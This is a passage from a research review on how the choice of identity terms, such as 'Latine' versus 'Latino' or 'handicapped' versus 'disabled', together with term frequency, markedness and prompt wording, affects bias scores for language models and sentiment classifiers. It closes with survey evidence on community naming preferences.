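| VADER | Sentiment | −0.27 | −0.13 |
| Google Cloud | Sentiment | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | Sentiment | −0.44 | −0.41 |

Both toxicity classifiers and TextBlob gave worse scores to the common terms, while VADER gave clearly worse scores to the clinical ones. A researcher using VADER would conclude that guideline terms increase bias, and one using Toxic-BERT would conclude the opposite.

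VADER scores text using a fixed list of words and some rules, so its result probably reflects the negative everyday meanings of "disorder", "deficit", "depression" and "loss". Other senses of a word may also affect TextBlob, which gave −0.50 to "My neighbour is a blind person" but only −0.10 when "mentally handicapped" replaced "blind". "Blind" is the more accepted term, but it has negative uses, such as "blind rage".

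These lists mix preferred and dispreferred terms. The common list includes "Deaf" and "Autistic", which many members of those groups prefer, and two phrases containing "handicapped", which many disabled people reject. On the clinical list, "hearing loss" is medically correct, but some Deaf people object to the idea that they have lost something. The average of 0.48 could come mainly from the "handicapped" phrases or from "autistic", which some people use as an insult online. Scoring each term separately would show which.

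The lists also name different conditions. Only autism, deafness and blindness appear on both, and the match for deafness is inexact because "hearing loss" includes people who are slightly hard of hearing. Depression and attention deficit disorder have no counterpart among the common terms. Part of the difference in measured bias between the lists may therefore come from the conditions they name rather than the wording.

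The clinical and common terms also differ in grammar. Venkit and Wilson (2021) say in *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities in Sentiment Analysis*, an earlier version of the study, that the clinical list follows the person-first convention. So a sentence with a clinical term may need "a friend with hearing loss", while one with a common term has "a deaf friend".

The size of the toxicity gap is uncertain too. The 2021 version used the same ten disability terms and reports the same number of sentences, but the original Toxic-BERT gave the common terms an average of 0.30 in tweets and 0.22 in Reddit comments. No weighted average of these two figures equals the later version's 0.48, so something else in the analysis must have changed. The clinical terms scored lower in both versions, averaging 0.13 in tweets and 0.07 in Reddit comments in the 2021 version.

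Venkit and colleagues also put the terms into ten templates, such as "I am a ___ student", and compared the scores with those for sentences that mentioned no group. Clinical terms raised the original Toxic-BERT's score by 0.01 and common terms by 0.06, a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.38. Clinical terms again lowered VADER's score more than common terms did, by 0.25 compared with 0.05. The effect had the same direction in both kinds of sentence, but its size depended heavily on the surrounding text.

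### Names for the same ethnic group

*ROBBIE*, by Esiobu and colleagues, lists the race and ethnicity terms with the five lowest and five highest rates of negative regard for each of five text-generating models. Several of these terms refer to people of Latin American origin.

| Model | Among the five lowest | Among the five highest |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | Latine | Latina |
| BlenderBot 3 (175B) | Latine | Latino, Hispanic |
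| BLOOM (7.1B) | none | Latin, Latina, Latino |
| LLaMA (7B) | none | Hispanic, Latina |
| GPT-2 XL | none | Latino |

This group would have ranked among those BlenderBot 3 described most favourably if a benchmark had used only "Latine", but among those it described least favourably if the benchmark had used only "Latino".

These terms are not exact synonyms. "Latina" refers to women, so the contrast in OPT-175B may partly reflect gender. "Hispanic" is gender-neutral, like "Latine", so the contrast in BlenderBot 3 is harder to attribute to gender. But "Hispanic" refers to a connection with Spain or the Spanish language, so it can include Spaniards and usually excludes Brazilians. The lists also give only the order of the terms, not how much their rates differ.

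"Latine" may have low rates because people who use it tend to write respectfully about the group, or because the models saw the word too rarely to learn many associations of any kind. Counting how often it appears in their pretraining corpora could help to check the second explanation.

Dispreferred terms did not always produce worse results. "Oriental", which many Asian Americans find offensive, was among the five terms with the least negative regard in GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA, "Native American" and "American Indian" were both among the lowest five, so the choice of name made little difference, at least by this ranking.

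A term can also have a high rate for reasons other than hostility towards the group. "White" was among the five terms with the most negative regard in both GPT-2 XL and OPT-175B. Writers seldom mention that a person is white unless race is relevant, so the word may appear unusually often in text about racism and conflict.

Esiobu and colleagues note that two-word names for Indigenous groups, such as "Alaska Native", tended to have low rates, while single words such as "Black" and "Latino" tended to have high ones. "Latine" is a single word with a low rate, so the number of words doesn't fully explain the pattern. They tested only base models, which have not had the human-feedback training that most chatbots receive, and they note that this training can greatly reduce toxicity. It could also narrow the gaps between terms, but a lower average rate does not guarantee that the terms have similar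 rates.

### "Female" and "girl"

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's model Gopher, measured associations between gender and jobs by comparing the probabilities of female and male words in the gap in "The [occupation] was a ___". The female words included "woman", "girl", "wife", "bride", "mother" and "female". The total probability of all the female words was higher than that of all the male words for 34.2% of the occupations, and lower for the rest.

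The measured bias was substantially lower when the researchers used only "male" and "female". Rauh and colleagues, drawing on their analysis of Gopher, give "female" and "girl" as an example of how a seemingly minor choice of term can affect the result.

The reason may be that some of these words convey more than gender. "Girl" suggests youth, and "wife" and "bride" suggest marriage, so a model may link them to particular jobs through age or family roles. "Male" and "female" have fewer of these associations, but sentences like "The nurse was a female" are unusual outside medical and police reports.

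The researchers also found no consistent relationship between a model's size and its gender bias across different prompts and gender terms. Someone who had tested only one template with one pair of words might have reported that larger models were more biased or less biased.

### Separating the word from grammar and chance

To isolate the effect of a term, researchers need to know how much the result changes for other reasons. They can estimate this by changing one thing at a time.

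| Comparison | What changes |
|---|---|
| The same prompt, run twice | Nothing, so any difference is due to chance |
| Two ways of asking the same question about "a deaf person" | The wording of the question |
| "A deaf person" and "a person who is deaf" | Grammar |
| "A disabled person" and "a handicapped person" | The identity term |
| "A deaf person" and "a blind person" | The group |

The hearing category in Hutchinson and colleagues' study includes both "a deaf person" and "a person who is deaf", so their phrases could be used to test whether grammar changes the measured bias. But their published averages do not compare the two.

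Many comparisons of preferred and dispreferred wording change the term and the grammar together, so the term may account for only part of the difference in scores. Suppose a classifier gives a sentence a toxicity score of 0.30 with "a handicapped person", 0.26 with "a disabled person" and 0.20 with "a person with a disability". Changing "handicapped" to "disabled" accounts for 0.04 of the 0.10 gap between the first and last versions, and the change to person-first grammar accounts for the other 0.06.

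Replacing one identity term with another can make a sentence less natural even if the grammar stays the same. Rauh and colleagues doubt that comparing the probabilities of "gay marriage" and "straight marriage" is meaningful, because people rarely specify that a marriage is straight. The same problem can arise when comparing two names for one group if only one of them is common in a given phrase.

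Zhang and colleagues found that perplexity can rise sharply because of the word used for a group, not just the rest of the sentence. They recommend standardizing terms before scoring, for instance by changing "negroes" to "Black". This is sensible for comparing groups, because it prevents an outdated word from raising or lowering one group's score. But it also prevents the benchmark from showing how the model responds to the outdated word, which may still appear in old documents that users ask it to summarise.

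Differences between groups can also be much larger than those between names. In the Dutch version of WinoQueer, Beuk and Spanakis report that XLM-RoBERTa scored 90.46% for transgender people but only 37.41% overall. As with Full Gen Bias, adding synonyms for such a group can change the overall score without any change in the model, so a test of wording has to keep the mix of groups the same.

### Person-first and identity-first prompts

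"Person with autism" and "autistic person" make a useful test case because they refer to the same people and neither contains an insult. For *AUTALIC*, Rizvi and colleagues asked four models whether Reddit sentences were "ableist toward people with autism", "ableist toward autistic people" or "anti-autistic". They scored the answers against the annotators' labels using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when a model finds most of the ableist sentences without wrongly flagging many others.

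| Model | "People with autism" | "Autistic people" | "Anti-autistic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Person-first and identity-first wording gave nearly the same F1 scores, with a gap of 0.04 for Gemma 2 and 0.01 for the other three models. In a second round, the prompts included definitions and examples from the annotators' training, and the gap was 0.07 for Mistral and at most 0.01 for the other three. A majority of annotators rated only 242 of the 2,400 sentences as ableist, so a few different answers can noticeably change an F1 score.

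The "anti-autistic" question made more difference, particularly for Gemma 2 and Llama 3. But it replaces "ableist" as well as the name of the group, so it tests a different concept. Rizvi and colleagues interpret the change as a sign that the models do not recognise anti-autistic speech and ableism towards autistic people as the same thing.

The Reddit sentences stayed the same while the question changed, so the F1 scores show that models were about equally accurate with either wording. The scores do not measure hostility or show whether models would give an "autistic employee" and an "employee with autism" the same career advice.

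Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues (2026) later included the same contrast in *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication*. They gave models two versions of a prompt, one beginning "You are an autistic person" and the other "You are a person with autism", and kept to the opening's convention throughout each version. The paper does not report separate results for the two versions, so it cannot show whether the wording had an effect.

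The paper reports that models kept relying on keywords whichever prompt the researchers used, including one that told them to work out whether the speaker was an insider and to look for reclaimed terms such as "Aspie". In a small comparison of 15 sentences, two autistic annotators recognised when writers were using potentially derogatory words about themselves, while the models relied on the words' surface meaning. These results suggest that, for the models tested, the words in the text mattered more than the instructions. The models had at most 20 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

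### How much do answers vary anyway?

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) provides a baseline for recent models. It asked eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, whether they agreed with each of 200 statements containing stereotypes. It phrased the question in five ways that had the same meaning and allowed the same two answers, without changing the statement or its identity terms.

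In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, at least one of the five questions produced a different answer. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since models can answer the same prompt differently even at a setting meant to minimise randomness. The researchers therefore compared three wordings of the question with three identical prompts. Answers varied in 10.5% of cases with different wordings and 6.3% with identical prompts, a difference of about four percentage points (95% interval 1.0 to 7.5).

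The choice of question affected overall bias scores more than might be expected from these figures. Switching among the five questions could shift a model's score by 5.0 points (GPT-OSS 20B) to 14.0 points (Llama 3 70B). If a researcher asked one question about "disabled" people and a differently phrased one about "handicapped" people, a five-point gap could come entirely from the rest of the phrasing rather than the identity terms.

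The order of the models was more stable, and GPT-OSS 20B had the lowest score with every question. Changing the whole task had more effect. When the researchers presented the statements in the style of four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, 9 of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once.

Gan and colleagues also show how to reduce the error without running more prompts. A model's score based on 200 responses from a single template differed from its average over 360 templates by 10.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 points when the 200 responses were drawn at random from all the templates and statements. A comparison of identity terms should likewise use many templates, and the same ones for every term, so that differences between templates are not mistaken for differences between terms.

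This experiment measures sensitivity to questions, so it cannot show the size of an identity term's effect. It makes older results based on a few templates less convincing. However, the effects in *Automated Ableism* appeared in both social media sentences and templates, so prompt variation alone is unlikely to explain them.

### Dispreferred terms in current chat models

How a prompt presents a group still affects newer models. In their study of Straattaal, the Dutch urban youth variety, Oldenhof and colleagues found the strongest stereotypical associations in larger, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 0.87 out of 1. Presenting the model as a member of the group lowered scores by only 0.08. The study measured the effects of labels and supposed membership, but it did not compare a preferred label with a dispreferred one.

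*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) studied what models write when asked to speak as a member of a group. The way the prompt introduced the group significantly affected the results. Models sometimes switched to another language, but only for Hispanic personas. Repeating the test with "Latino" or "Latine" could show whether the word "Hispanic" or the group itself triggered the switch. In the text the models wrote, "latina" was characteristic of Hispanic women personas and "latinx" of Hispanic non-binary personas.

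Disability benchmarks for chat models usually compare a request that mentions disability with one that does not. *AccessEval* (2025) does this to look for differences in tone and factual errors. In one case, a model answered a question about visual impairment with advice on hearing aids and sign language. "Visual impairment" and "hearing impairment" share a word, so repeating the question with "blind" would test whether the clinical term contributed to the mistake.

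None of these studies tests a current chat model on the same request worded once with a preferred term and once with a dispreferred one. The closest evidence is the pilot by Ostrow and Lopez, in which "straight" and "heterosexual" produced similar results. Both words are widely accepted, though, so the pilot is weak evidence of how "gay" compares with "homosexual", or "disabled" with "handicapped".

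A direct test would have to distinguish several responses to a question such as "Can my handicapped brother get a free bus pass?" The model could refuse to answer, tell the user not to say "handicapped", use "disabled" without comment, or repeat the user's word. It could also give less accurate information about the pass. A refusal or a wrong answer would clearly harm the user, but people may disagree about whether the model should correct the user's wording. An employer writing a job advertisement might welcome the correction, while someone who has called himself handicapped for fifty years might find it insulting.

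Scoring only the final answer would miss some of these differences. When Gan and colleagues required models to choose an answer and explain it, the choice and the explanation did not match in 34.2% of responses. In most of these cases, the model chose the stereotypical answer but did not endorse the stereotype in its explanation. A model could similarly give identical advice about the bus pass in both versions but add a lecture on vocabulary in only one.

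## Does frequency in training text explain the measured bias?

A term's frequency in the pretraining corpus could affect a bias score in two ways. A model may treat people worse when the term for them is rare. In an example from Smith and colleagues, a user mentioned "BIPOC moms" (Black, Indigenous and people of colour), and BlenderBot 2.0 replied that it did not know the term. Rarity may also distort the measurement, because a sentence with a rare word has a low probability whatever the model has learned about the group. Developers can address confused replies by adding training text, but they need a better test to correct a distorted measurement.

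### Counting terms in four corpora

For *ROBBIE*, Esiobu and colleagues counted HolisticBias terms in four collections of English text: Common Crawl (642 million web documents), OpenWebText2 (17 million, also from the web), Wikipedia (6 million) and HackerNews, a technology forum (0.8 million). They recorded document frequency, so a page that mentions "transgender" fifty times counts once.

| Term | Common Crawl | OpenWebText2 | Wikipedia | HackerNews |
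|---|---|---|---|---|
| white | 8.66% | 9.32% | 6.29% | 3.65% |
| black | 7.73% | 6.62% | 5.44% | 4.02% |
| female | 3.49% | 2.69% | 3.75% | 0.94% |
| male | 2.70% | 2.24% | 2.50% | 1.05% |
| Hispanic | 0.38% | 0.35% | 0.79% | 0.09% |
| transgender | 0.30% | 0.54% | 0.12% | 0.06% |
| queer | 0.25% | 0.24% | 0.10% | 0.03% |

"Transgender" appears in a small share of Common Crawl documents, but that is still about 1.9 million documents, so a model trained on them would have plenty of examples. The share is more than four times as high in OpenWebText2 as in Wikipedia.

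The figures for "black" and "white" greatly overstate how often these words describe people, because both usually refer to colours. Esiobu and colleagues published only the ten most common terms for each kind of identity. "Hispanic" is tenth for race, so "Latino" and "Latine" must be rarer, but the paper gives no figures for them. Readers therefore cannot check whether "Latine" had low rates of negative regard because it was rare in the models' training text.

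### Comparing bias with frequency on four axes

Esiobu and colleagues then asked whether bias is greater on axes where some terms are much more frequent than others. For four of the HolisticBias axes, they compared the spread of term frequencies with the bias that Smith and colleagues had measured in two chatbots. The spread below is the standard deviation of the ten most common terms' document frequencies, in percentage points, and the bias is Full Gen Bias multiplied by 1,000.

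| Axis | Spread of frequencies | Bias in BlenderBot 2.0 | Bias in DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1.09 | 5.40 | 2.20 |
| Gender and sex | 1.22 | 7.47 | 2.61 |
| Race and ethnicity | 3.09 | 5.78 | 3.09 |
| Age | 4.74 | 4.28 | 2.31 |

Esiobu and colleagues found no strong relation between the spread in term frequency and the measured bias. Axes with a larger spread tended to show less bias in BlenderBot 2.0 (rank correlation −0.4) and more in DialoGPT (0.4). Rank correlation compares only the order of the axes and runs from −1 to 1.

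Four axes are too few to conclude much from either correlation. Four items can be ranked in 24 orders, and 18 of these would give a correlation at least as far from zero. Even a perfect correlation, positive or negative, would arise by chance one time in twelve. The correlations also change to −0.8 and 0 when all the terms on each axis are included instead of the ten most common.

The counts also come from four collections that do not include Reddit conversations, which both chatbots largely learned from. Esiobu and colleagues say that this rules out a direct comparison. Words with other meanings inflate the spread as well. Without "white" and "black", the spread for race would be 1.4 points instead of 3.1. We also cannot tell from a single figure for each axis whether a model treats people worse when they use the rarer terms.

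### Evidence from individual terms

Smith and colleagues had already made a more suitable comparison. They plotted how BlenderBot 2.0 replied to each term against the term's frequency in the chatbot's own pretraining data. Few terms were both common and confusing, which fits the idea that models handle familiar words better. The exceptions included "pan", "ace" and "poly", which name sexualities but also have other meanings. The model may rarely have seen these words used about people, so counting every occurrence could overstate how familiar it is with them as identity terms.

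Frequency explained other differences less well. Whatever their frequency, terms for gender and sex tended to draw curious or confused replies, while terms for body type did not. Sympathy accounted for 31% of the chatbot's Full Gen Bias and confusion for only about 7%, so even if rarity caused all the confusion, most of the measured bias would need another explanation.

Researchers can test this more thoroughly with models whose training data is public. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, used two such models, OLMo 2 and Pythia, and samples of the text that each had learned from. They examined pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". For each pair, they measured how strongly the group word and the description go together in the training text, using pointwise mutual information (PMI):

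PMI(u, v) = log [ p(u, v) / (p(u) × p(v)) ]

Here u is the group word ("Italy"), v is the description ("lazy"), and p(u, v) is the probability that they occur together. PMI is positive when two words occur together more often than chance predicts. The researchers compared the PMI for "lazy" with the PMI for "diligent". Subtracting one from the other cancels p(u), so the difference does not depend directly on how common "Italy" is.

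Yahia and colleagues then correlated these differences with the models' preference for the stereotypes, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. They found no correlation before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and significant for both models, on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The models' preferences therefore correlated with how the text described a group, even after controlling for word frequency. However, this does not prove that the text caused the preferences, or that frequency has no effect of its own.

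Some variation in bias cannot come from term frequency. Yahia and colleagues compared ten copies of a small Pythia model, trained on the same data with different random seeds, so each term appeared equally often in every copy's training data. The copies' scores for stereotypes about physical appearance still differed by up to 19.4 percentage points, while their scores for the whole benchmark differed by only 3.9 points.

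Researchers have compared models trained on 25 mixtures of text. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks, but moved race scores up on one benchmark and down on the other. This is weak evidence about frequency, because removing a source changes both what the text says about groups and how often it names them.

Larger models do not necessarily depend less on frequency. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, when verb frequencies pointed to the wrong answer, scores on a 100-point scale fell by 13.7 points for Llama 3 70B and 12.3 points for the 8B version. It is unknown whether the same holds for identity terms.

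### How a rare word lowers a sentence's probability

The evidence that frequency distorts the measurement is stronger, at least for likelihood-based measures. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A rare word has a low probability in almost any position, so it lowers the product whether the sentence praises the group or insults it. If the model splits the word into several tokens, each one adds another factor below one.

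Suppose a sentence contains an identity term and five other tokens, and the model gives each of the five a probability of 0.1.

| Identity term | Probability of the term | Probability of the sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, one token | 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | 14.7 |
| Rare, one token | 0.001 | 1 in 100 million | 21.5 |
| Rare, two tokens | 0.001 × 0.9 | 1 in 111 million | 14.1 |

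The model predicts the rest of the sentence equally well whichever term is used, so nothing in the example represents an attitude to the group. Yet replacing the common term with the rare one-token term raises the perplexity by almost half. The two-token term makes the sentence even less probable but gives it the lowest perplexity, because perplexity averages over tokens and the second half of a word is easy to predict from the first. Ranking terms by perplexity could therefore give a different order from ranking them by raw probability.

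Smith and colleagues partly controlled for token count. Their lists of the highest- and lowest-perplexity terms on each axis include only terms with the same number of tokens, so token count does not explain why "wheelchair-bound" ranked among the most predictable ability terms in BlenderBot 2.0, or why "wheelchair-user" ranked among the least predictable in GPT-2.

Frequency and grammar might still explain the measured bias. "Wheelchair-bound parents" is a normal English phrase, but most people would write "parents who use wheelchairs" rather than "wheelchair-user parents".

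### Nonsense words as a baseline

HolisticBias includes a few nonsense words, such as "blicket", to show how models handle unfamiliar words. In both GPT-2 and BlenderBot 2.0, sentences with these words had much higher perplexities than sentences with real terms. The nonsense words name no real group, so high perplexity alone is not evidence of bias.

In Esiobu and colleagues' tests of negative regard, nonsense words had much less effect on what models wrote. The table compares the nonsense word that had the highest rate of negative regard with the ability term that had the highest rate in these three models, "with Tourette syndrome".

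| Model | All prompts | Worst nonsense word (95% interval) | "With Tourette syndrome" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 18.5% | 12.5–21.9% | 32.2–44.4% |
| BlenderBot 3 (30B) | 31.9% | 28.1–40.0% | 48.1–60.3% |
| BlenderBot 3 (175B) | 29.7% | 23.4–34.7% | 39.7–52.2% |

The same pattern holds across all 17 tested combinations of model and settings. In 16 of them, the background rate lies within the interval for the worst nonsense word, and in the other it is above that interval. An unfamiliar word alone therefore did not make the text unusually negative. The high rates for Tourette syndrome more probably reflect how the training text describes the condition.

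The nonsense words are an imperfect baseline. One of them, "fitch", is also a surname and the name of a credit-rating agency, so models may have associations with it. More importantly, a rare identity term differs from a word that nobody uses, because a model may have seen the term in a handful of documents and could learn hostility from them if most were hostile.

### Rare names

Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, report both bias and overfitting for first names that a model has seen only a few times. An overfitted model has learned particular examples too closely and generalises badly from them. For instance, if a rare name appeared mainly in crime reports, the model might associate anyone with that name with crime.

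Frequency can also explain results that look like learned attitudes. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) links negative bias in embeddings to racial animus, but only through the frequency of names. Without counting the names, a researcher might have attributed the whole relationship to negative associations in the text.

In other cases, rarity may hide bias. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) tested whether models associate Turkish and Kurdish names differently with pleasant and unpleasant words, and found no significant difference. The researchers warn that the Kurdish names may not occur often enough in the training text for the models to have learned society's prejudice.

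The amount of training text may also affect measured bias across whole languages. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), bias scores were 0.017 lower in languages with little training text, after adjustment for the type of model and question. The difference is small, but individual models' averages in English spanned only 0.031, from 0.521 to 0.552. The researchers argue that lower scores do not mean fairer models.

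### Markedness

The frequency of a term can differ from the amount of text about the group it names. In Common Crawl, 48% of documents contain "he" or a related pronoun and 27% contain "she" or a related one, yet "female" appears in more documents than "male". Esiobu and colleagues suggest that writers use "female" to signal a departure from a male default, an example of markedness.

Templates have to name every group, so they may compare a familiar phrase, such as "a Black president", with an odd one, such as "a white president".

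Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, found signs of this in tests of sentiment. They trained ten models to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive, then inserted the names of six racial and ethnic groups into sentences such as "A White cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". For each group, they calculated a gap:

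gap = error rate for the group − average error rate over all six groups

One of these error rates is the share of positive or neutral sentences that the model wrongly labels negative. The largest discrepancy the researchers report came from templates written at Amazon, where the gap in this rate was significantly above zero for White people in most of the models. Results for African Americans were often similar. The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models for a label without the extra training, so that training was probably not the cause.

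Because each group's gap is measured from the average, an unusual result for one group also changes the results for the others. Suppose a model wrongly labels 14% of sentences about White people as negative, and 8% of those about each of five other groups. The average of the six rates is 9%, so the gap is 5 points for White people and −1 point for each other group. Those five groups appear to get favourable treatment only because the error rate for White people raises the average.

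Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the White results come from markedness rather than real bias, but they have not shown this. They say a convincing test would require training a model on text that names every group with equal consistency. Models may instead have learned a negative association from text about racism and conflict, where writers do specify that someone is white. This would be a real association rather than an effect of unfamiliarity, although not necessarily hostility towards white people.

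As a control, Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing "a White CEO" with "a CEO", or with a sentence that has a neutral placeholder instead of a race. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025), in *Introducing MARB*, had already built a dataset for comparisons with unmarked text. They took 28,500 sentences from the web that contain "a person", "a woman" or "a man" and added a descriptor, so that "I was talking to a woman" became "I was talking to a trans woman". They measured how much the descriptor changed each sentence's perplexity. Comparing each sentence with its own unmarked version removes differences in topic and style.

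They summarised the changes with a rank-based effect size:

r = (R₊ − R₋) / (R₊ + R₋)

To calculate r, they ranked the changes in perplexity by size. R₊ is the sum of the ranks for sentences whose perplexity rose, and R₋ is the sum for those whose perplexity fell. r is 1 if the descriptor raised the perplexity of every sentence. Ranks make it easier to compare models with different vocabularies.

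All the race, gender identity and sexuality descriptors tested raised perplexity, including majority terms such as "white" and "heterosexual". A rise in perplexity is therefore not evidence of bias against a minority. Race terms raised it less in sentences about women than in those about men, and the difference was especially large for "Asian". The pattern is similar in a 20-billion-word collection of news text, where "Asian" came before 0.13% of uses of "woman" and 0.05% of uses of "man".

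MARB's baseline does not remove the effects of the descriptor's frequency or token count. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez discarded the shortest sentences, where an extra word matters most, but acknowledge that length still affects the results. They also generally used one descriptor for each racial group or type of disability, and chose lower-case "black" partly because it was probably more common in the training data. The published results therefore cannot show whether models assign lower probability to preferred names than to other names for the same group.

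Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink (2026), in *QueerGen*, separated the effect of naming any identity from the effect of naming a queer one. They had 14 models complete sentences about, for example, "the neighbor", "the straight neighbor" and "the gay neighbor". The difference between the last and the first has two parts:

gay − unmarked = (gay − straight) + (straight − unmarked)

A test that compares only "the gay neighbor" with "the neighbor" would count the whole difference as an effect of sexuality, including any part caused by adding a label at all. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash models, completions were most positive for people with non-queer labels and negative on average for people with no label. Most of the masked models, an older type that fills gaps in text, also gave the most positive completions for non-queer labels, but the least positive for queer labels. The sentiment tool scored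 only the word the model added, so the labels could not affect the score directly.

However, some of the non-queer labels, such as "allosexual" (not asexual) and "heteroromantic", are probably rarer than "gay" or "lesbian". The averages for queer and non-queer labels may therefore still reflect differences in frequency. Comparing only "straight" with "gay" would reduce this problem, although "straight" has several other meanings.

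### Controlling for frequency

The simplest control is to compare terms with similar frequencies and the same number of tokens. A preferred term is not always rarer than an offensive one. In Kaneko and Bollegala's counts from Wikipedia and books, "autistic" occurs 3,343 times, and a slur for people with intellectual disabilities occurs 2,647 times. But those words name different groups. Two names for one group, such as "Latino" and "Latine", may differ greatly in frequency, and excluding such pairs would leave out the most important comparisons. With a long list of terms, researchers can instead keep every pair and include frequency and token count in a statistical model.

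Subtracting a baseline works for individual pairs. Take the sentences "My ___ brother needs pity" and "My ___ brother needs shoes", and suppose that a model gives them these log-probabilities:

| Term | "needs pity" | "needs shoes" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| disabled | −20 | −18 | −2 |
| handicapped | −23 | −21 | −2 |

Both sentences are less probable with "handicapped" than with "disabled", but the difference between their scores is the same. The lower probabilities are therefore not evidence that the model associates "handicapped" more strongly with pity. If the pity sentence had scored −22 with "handicapped", the difference would have been −1, and the model would have associated "handicapped" with pity more strongly than "disabled".

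This subtraction cancels a general penalty for rarity, but it cannot make up for associations that the model never learned. Adding a nonsense word such as "blicket" to the table would help reveal such cases. If the nonsense word and a rare identity term gave nearly the same differences across many sentence pairs, the model would probably have learned little about the term, and researchers should not treat the term's score as evidence of fairness.

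Researchers also need to separate a word's senses when they count it. They could label a random sample of the documents that contain "black" and estimate how many refer to people. If the share were 20%, the 7.73% for Common Crawl would fall to about 1.5%. They would need to do the same for "straight", "blind" and "pan", and repeat the work for each corpus, because the mix of senses differs between, for example, a technology forum and an encyclopedia. A count that ignores capitalization also cannot separate "Deaf", which many members of the Deaf community prefer, from "deaf".

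Only an experiment on the training data could show directly whether frequency causes bias. Researchers could replace "handicapped" with "disabled" in a random share of documents, train otherwise identical models on the original and altered text, and compare how the models respond to each word. Pythia's developers have studied how the frequency of gendered terms affects gender bias, but Yahia and colleagues note that this work covers only gender. An experiment on different words for the same group would need several models for each version of the text, because scores for a single type of bias can vary by 19 points between random seeds.

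## Who decides what a community prefers, and for how long?

Researchers can count how often a word occurs in a corpus, but to call it community-preferred they need evidence of what community members prefer. A survey can provide this if its report says who answered, when they answered, which terms they could choose from, and whether they were choosing a word for themselves or for the whole group. Labels such as "preferred" and "recommended" usually leave these details out.

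### Surveys, organisations, guides and panels

A large random sample gives the best estimate of what most members of a group say they want. *Latinx Awareness Has Doubled Among U.S. Hispanics Since 2019* (Noe-Bustamante, Martinez and Lopez, 2024) reports a survey of 5,078 Hispanic adults by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Pew used panels recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, and people could answer in English or Spanish. For a sample of that size, chance error on a result near 50% is about 1.4 percentage points either way, or somewhat more after weighting. Even so, the sample had too few lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents to report separately, so Pew combined them into one group, and it did not identify transgender respondents.

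Research teams usually work with much smaller panels. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) surveyed 110 disabled people, but split them among seven surveys on different kinds of disability, so each survey had only 15 or 16 respondents. A panel this small can explain why a phrase offends, but it can't give a precise estimate of how many people prefer a term. If 12 people in a random sample of 16 preferred one, the 95% interval for the whole group would run from about 50% to 90%. This sample also wasn't random, since every participant had a university degree and some experience of diversity or disability training.

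Advocacy organisations can take a position on behalf of groups too small for a national poll, although their active members may not be typical of those groups. These organisations also change their positions. Noe-Bustamante and colleagues note that one Latino civil rights organisation stopped using "Latinx" in 2021.

Style guides are easy to cite but can be out of date. The American Psychological Association recommended person-first wording in 2010, but in 2020 it began advising writers to choose wording that suits the context, such as the participants' own preference. Hutchinson and colleagues labelled disability phrases using guidelines dated from 2005 to 2018, so some of the labels in their 2020 paper may rest on advice that was 15 years old.

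Another view is that individuals, rather than groups, should decide. *Intersectional Inquiry, on the Ground and in the Algorithm* (2023) calls it a basic premise of disability advocacy that non-disabled people should follow the words each disabled person chooses. This works well in conversation, where one person can ask another. But the template "I have a ___ friend" doesn't describe anyone in particular, so a benchmark designer has nobody to ask and must rely on a summary of many people's preferences.

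### "Hispanic", "Latino", "Latinx" and "Latine"

In Pew's November 2023 survey, 52% of Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" for the group, 29% preferred "Latino", and 3% preferred the gender-neutral "Latinx" or "Latine". Only 4% had ever used "Latinx" for themselves. The results were almost the same in October 2025, when 54% of 4,923 Hispanic adults preferred "Hispanic" and 30% preferred "Latino", according to Pew Research Center's *The many ways U.S. Hispanics describe their identity*.

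"Hispanic" is also the most frequent of the four terms in the web text that Esiobu and colleagues counted. For the group as a whole, a designer would therefore choose it first whether they counted words or asked members.

Of the 47% of Hispanic adults who had heard of "Latinx", 75% said that nobody should use it for the group, so these opponents made up about 35% of all Hispanic adults (0.75 × 0.47). ABC News' *Awareness of 'Latinx' increases among US Latinos* gives the 75% as a share of everyone surveyed, and benchmark designers who relied on this article to choose a label would overstate the opposition. Only 18% had heard of "Latine", so its low support partly reflects unfamiliarity.

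Preferences also differ by age and origin within the group, which national figures do not show. Pew Research Center's *U.S. Hispanics’ preferences among pan-ethnic terms* reports that 65% of those aged 65 and over preferred "Hispanic", compared with 43% of those under 30. In the 2025 survey, most people of South American origin preferred "Latino".

People may also choose one word for the group and another for themselves. Among those who had used "Latinx" for themselves, 61% still preferred "Hispanic" or "Latino" for the group. In 2025, 53% of Hispanic adults most often described themselves with a label that included their country of origin, such as "Mexican" or "Cuban American", and 27% with one such as "Hispanic" or "Latino". The best term for the template "I am ___" may therefore differ from the best one for "___ people are".

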